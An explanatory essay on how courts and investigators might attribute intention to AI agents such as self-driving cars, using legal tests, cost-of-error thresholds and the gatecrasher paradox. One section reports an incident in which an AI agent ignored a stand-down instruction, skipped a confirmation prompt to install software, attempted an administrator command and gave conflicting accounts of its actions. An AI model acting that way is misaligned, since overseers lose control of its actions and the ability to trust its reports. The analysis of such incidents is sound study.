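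English courts have not fully settled whether foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intention or is only evidence of it. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But in a 2003 case about two defendants who had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river, the Court of Appeal held that *Woollin* had not yet laid down a substantive rule of law and that the trial judge had therefore gone too far in telling the jury that such foresight was enough, according to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA).

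The distinction often matters little in practice. In another case summarised in LCCSA (2008), a teenager started a fire in his home while his family slept and walked away once it had taken hold. The court called it an "overwhelming" inference that he had appreciated the virtual certainty of death or serious injury.

### Applying virtual certainty to a car

Virtual certainty concerns how likely the harm is after the defendant acts. The intention quotient concerns how close the agent comes to the most harmful option available. In each of these situations, the car takes the most dangerous option and has a quotient of 1:

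| Situation | Lowest probability of collision | The car's probability | Agency | Virtually certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating on the wet street | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| Pedestrian already in front of the car | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Driving at a pedestrian on a dry, open street | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes |

On the wet street, the car cannot meet the *Nedrick* test, because four pedestrians in ten escape. In the second row, a collision is virtually certain, but it would have been almost as certain whatever the car did, so it is doubtful that the car's choice caused it. Only in the third row does a court have a strong case both that a collision was virtually certain and that the car's choice caused it. The analyst should therefore report the car's own probability of a collision along with the quotient and agency.

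A low probability of harm does not rule out intention when causing it was the agent's purpose. *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss. If it hits, the assassin intended to kill. So a court could find that the car on the wet street intended the collision, but only with evidence that it was aiming at the pedestrian.

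The second half of the test is about what the agent believed. A car that estimated the probability of a collision at 0.1 when it accelerated did not appreciate that a collision was virtually certain, whatever the true probability was.

### Presuming intention from consequences

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of the *Smith* problem in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing someone but denied that he had done so "purposely or knowingly", as the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend "the ordinary consequences" of their voluntary acts.

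The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision that had upheld Sandstrom's conviction. A juror could have taken the instruction to mean that the killing conclusively proved intention, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either way, the state would no longer have had to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

An intention quotient could become a presumption of this kind if a court treated any quotient above, for example, 0.75 as establishing intention unless the manufacturer showed otherwise. The manufacturer would then have to disprove a conclusion that the number alone does not support. A court can avoid this by treating the quotient as one piece of evidence. *Sandstrom* concerns criminal trials, and civil law is freer to use presumptions, for instance when a manufacturer has destroyed the only copy of the software.

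### Can the thresholds match legal standards?

Cano Córdoba suggests that users of the method can adapt its thresholds to different standards of proof, such as beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases and the less demanding preponderance of the evidence in civil ones. It makes sense to require stronger evidence when the consequences are more serious. But the quotient is not a probability of intention, so an analyst cannot meet a 90% standard by setting the upper threshold at 0.9.

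Suppose testing showed how often attackers and other cars reach two possible limits:

| Upper limit | Attackers that reach it | Other cars that reach it | Probability of an attacker if 1 car in 1,000 is one | Probability of an attacker if 1 car in 10 is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5% | 11% | 93% |

Raising the limit makes a finding more reliable in both columns but also misses more attackers. At a limit of 0.95, a finding has a 93% probability of being correct where attackers are common and 11% where they are rare, so no single limit corresponds to "beyond reasonable doubt" in every setting.

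A higher limit may not help much. A car that always accelerates because it is in a hurry can have a quotient of 1, so it reaches every limit. If 1% of the other cars drive like that, at least 1% will always reach the limit. To exclude these cars, the analyst needs a different test, such as checking whether the car still accelerates when nobody is near the road.

A strict upper limit can leave the analyst without a verdict. In the pedestrian study, the car that the researchers had built to hit pedestrians had a quotient of 0.84 after 21 traces. With an upper limit of 0.9, the analyst could not have reached a verdict at that point.

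### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A more principled way to set a threshold is to compare how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the car intended the collision, given all the evidence. Let *B* be the harm from wrongly blaming the car for an intentional collision, and *C* the harm from wrongly clearing it.

If the court finds intention, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. If it does not, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. A finding of intention has the lower expected cost when:

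*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the balance of probabilities. If wrongful blame is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that wrongful blame is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, so these figures are only a guide.

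The analyst applies this threshold to the posterior probability, after comparing the rival explanations and including the prior odds. In the example with three kinds of car, an attack becomes more likely than not only after eight independent failures to brake, and its probability exceeds 0.9 only after twelve.

If one careful car in a thousand has a constant fault, the probability of an attack never reaches either threshold, however much more of the same evidence investigators collect. It peaks at about 26% after nine failures, then falls, because a faulty car never brakes and an attacker sometimes does.

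How much harm a wrong finding does depends on what else the court can do. Lord Steyn accepted in *Woollin* that the virtual-certainty test might exclude a murder conviction for a terrorist whose bomb kills someone trying to defuse it. He thought this tolerable because the terrorist could still get a life sentence for manslaughter. Similarly, if a manufacturer would still be liable for a car's reckless driving, wrongly finding no intention does less harm. If this reduces *C* to a third, wrongful blame is 27 times as bad as wrongful clearance, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.96.

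A regulator deciding on a recall weighs the possible errors differently from a court. If leaving an attacking car on the road is 20 times as bad as recalling a harmless model, the threshold for a recall is only 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The 16% probability of an attack after five failures would justify a recall, even though it is far too low for a finding of intention in court. The regulator should describe the recall as a precaution and avoid suggesting that it has found an attack.

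### Disposition and the gatecrasher paradox

Evidence that a car tends to drive at pedestrians does not automatically show that it did so on the day of the crash. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem, now known as the gatecrasher paradox. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There are no tickets or other evidence of who climbed the fence. The organizer picks a spectator at random and sues for the price of admission.

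An organizer sues one of a thousand spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 0.501, so on the balance of probabilities the organizer should apparently win. But the organizer could then sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Most people feel that even the first claim should fail.

The case for accepting such evidence is stronger than it looks. A court that found against everyone would make 499 mistakes, while one that found against nobody would make 501. If a witness who is right 70% of the time can decide a civil case, it also seems odd to ignore a statistic that makes the same conclusion 95% probable. And if only evidence from the day counted, a manufacturer could protect itself by recording as little as possible.

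On the other hand, the rodeo's figures would be the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid, while a witness's account would probably have been different. Relying on the figures alone also removes a reason to behave well, since a spectator would expect to lose in court even after paying. Similarly, a manufacturer that will lose every case about a particular model has less reason to make sure that the cars already on the road drive safely.

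Some evidence about cars is the same kind of evidence as in the rodeo case. Suppose 60% of a manufacturer's cars run software that attacks pedestrians, and nobody knows which software the car in question had. The statistic applies to that car only because it belongs to the fleet.

Tests of the exact software are much better evidence, because a car with different software would have given different results. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the log records the state completely, the tests can show what the car chose at that moment. But logs have gaps, and the test results would be the same even if the pedestrian had stumbled into the side of the car.

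On balance, a court should use evidence of the car's disposition but should not decide this case on that evidence alone. It should also have at least one fact from the day of the collision that is more probable if the car was pursuing the pedestrian than if it was not, such as a logged command to steer towards the pedestrian just after the camera detected them. A regulator considering a recall does not need such a fact, because a recall depends on how the cars will drive in future.

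### Should machine intention matter in law?

All this assumes that a court should ask what the car intended. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people who make and use them to objective standards. In the crash case, a court would then ask whether the car drove as safely as it reasonably should have. Others, including Chiappetta and Mahari with their Functional Intentionality Test (2026), want the law to recognize degrees of machine intention.

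Ashton's paper contains arguments for both positions. Some offences, including murder and attempts to commit other crimes, require intention. Without a definition of intention for software, people could escape such laws by letting their software break them. Developers also need a definition to prevent their agents from intending to break the law.

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no model of the world and react only to what they observe. A court that insisted on actual foresight would never find that such an agent intended anything, and the agent's owner might escape prosecution too. Ashton concludes that courts must either judge the intentions of machines objectively or accept this loophole.

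Ashton tries to define intention in terms of things an investigator could inspect. An agent directly intends a result if it chooses an action that can foreseeably cause the result, and it desires or aims for that result. To assess desire, Ashton suggests using the agent's value function, which estimates how well the agent will do from each state.

In Ashton's example, a delivery drone crosses a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. The middle square is a no-fly zone. The drone's cost is the distance it flies, so two diagonal moves through the middle cost 2.8, while the best route around it costs 3.4. One drone flies through the zone with an expected cost of 2.8 at the start, so it had planned that route. Another had an expected cost of 3.4 at the start because it had planned to go around, but the wind blew it off course and into the zone. The two recorded paths are identical,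 but the value functions show which drone chose to enter the zone.

The example shows how to tell a choice from an accident, but not how to tell a goal from a side effect. Ashton concludes that the first drone directly intended to enter the zone, because the middle square had the highest value of those it could reach. But the drone entered the zone only to take a short route, just as the parcel robot crossed the puddle because that corridor was shorter. The drone would have flown the same way if the middle square had no special status.

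Ashton has a separate category for side effects, *oblique* intention, which follows *Woollin*. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it knows that the effect is almost certain. This category would suit the drone better, but it again requires knowledge, and the drone may have no representation of the no-fly zone.

Objective standards seem better for compensation. An injured pedestrian needs the money whether the car was malicious or badly designed, and should not have to prove what a neural network was aiming for. The history of *Smith* is a reason to be cautious about using such standards in criminal law. Parliament rejected a rule that allowed courts to attribute an intention to someone who may not have had it. A court would bring back a similar rule if it used an objective test to attribute an intention to a car and then treated that intention as the manufacturer's own.

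Evidence of what the car was aiming for would still be useful under objective standards. If engineers deliberately rewarded it for hitting people, tests of its driving can help show that their plan worked. The engineers' intention needs separate evidence, such as their emails and design documents.

### Separating what an incident establishes

Readers often remember the strongest phrase in a report, so investigators' choice of words matters. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) offers a useful model for wording a finding. It describes an incident at a university laboratory, where an AI agent ran daily operations with almost unrestricted access to a computer.

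The lab's head had considered a software tool and decided against it. An AI agent that reviewed another agent's work told that agent to "stand down" on installing the tool, and the agent acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The agent that had been told to stand down presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had identified. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and immediately started installing it.

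The first attempt stopped at a prompt that required confirmation. The agent repeated the command with an option that skipped the prompt. It installed 107 components and overwrote the list of its existing skills. It then installed software system-wide and tried to run a command as administrator, which the computer blocked. About twelve minutes after the exchange began, the head noticed and told it to stop.

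Read quickly, the record looks like deliberate disobedience. Cuadros and Maiga divide their conclusions into three groups:

- The incident *establishes* that the agent went from analysis to unauthorized installation after it had received ordinary technical content, despite earlier instructions, in a setting where its guidelines conflicted.
- It *suggests but does not establish* that other models would make the same kind of error, in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighs a specific prohibition.
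- It *does not establish* how often this happens, what mechanism produced it, or whether the forwarded thread caused it at all.

Cuadros and Maiga also match each important claim to its source, such as a shell log or a comparison of two versions of a file. This matters because the agent gave conflicting accounts. It first reported, unprompted, a technical failure caused by a missing component, then described a policy violation in a later structured interview. They treat both accounts as outputs of the agent and rely mainly on the logs to establish what it did. One of them had built and operated the system, which is another good reason to let readers check the sources.

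The weakest part of the report is its title. "Ambient persuasion" implies that the thread persuaded the agent, which the incident does not establish. The report calls the term provisional, but a reader who sees only the title will miss that.

### A finding for the pedestrian case

An investigator with the results of the pedestrian study could write a finding like this:

> Does the evidence indicate that the car's driving policy favoured hitting the pedestrian? The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. In the recorded sequence, the car's intention quotient was 0.73 and its agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 required for a verdict. With twenty variants of the sequence added, the quotient was 0.84 and agency was 0.50, which met the thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. These findings are established if the environment model is correct.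 They suggest but do not establish that, on streets like this one, the car tends to choose actions that make hitting a pedestrian more likely. The variants include only sequences that end in a collision, and the analysis stopped as soon as it reached a verdict. Both choices may have affected the result. The evidence does not show that the car was aiming at this pedestrian, that it had detected them behind the truck, or that braking would have saved them. It also does not give a probability that the car intended the collision, or show what the manufacturer or owner intended.

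The finding uses the word "intended" only to name the method's own measures or to rule out a conclusion, and otherwise leaves it to the court, as forensic standards advise. A title such as "Analysis of the car's driving policy" would suit it better than "Deliberate collision at a crosswalk", which asserts the intention that the court has to decide.

The investigator can then list the evidence that would change each part:

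| Claim | Present evidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The recording alone gives no verdict | Calculation on the recorded sequence | Better data on the wet road or the pedestrian's movements; an earlier part of the recording |
| The car tends to favour collisions | Twenty variants | A fixed number of new variants, including encounters without a collision |
| The car was aiming at this pedestrian | None beyond its general tendency | Logged steering towards the pedestrian; a test of whether it still accelerates on an empty street |
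| The car had registered the pedestrian | None | Camera and object-detection logs from the seconds before impact |
| The manufacturer wanted this behaviour | None | The reward function, internal messages and test reports |
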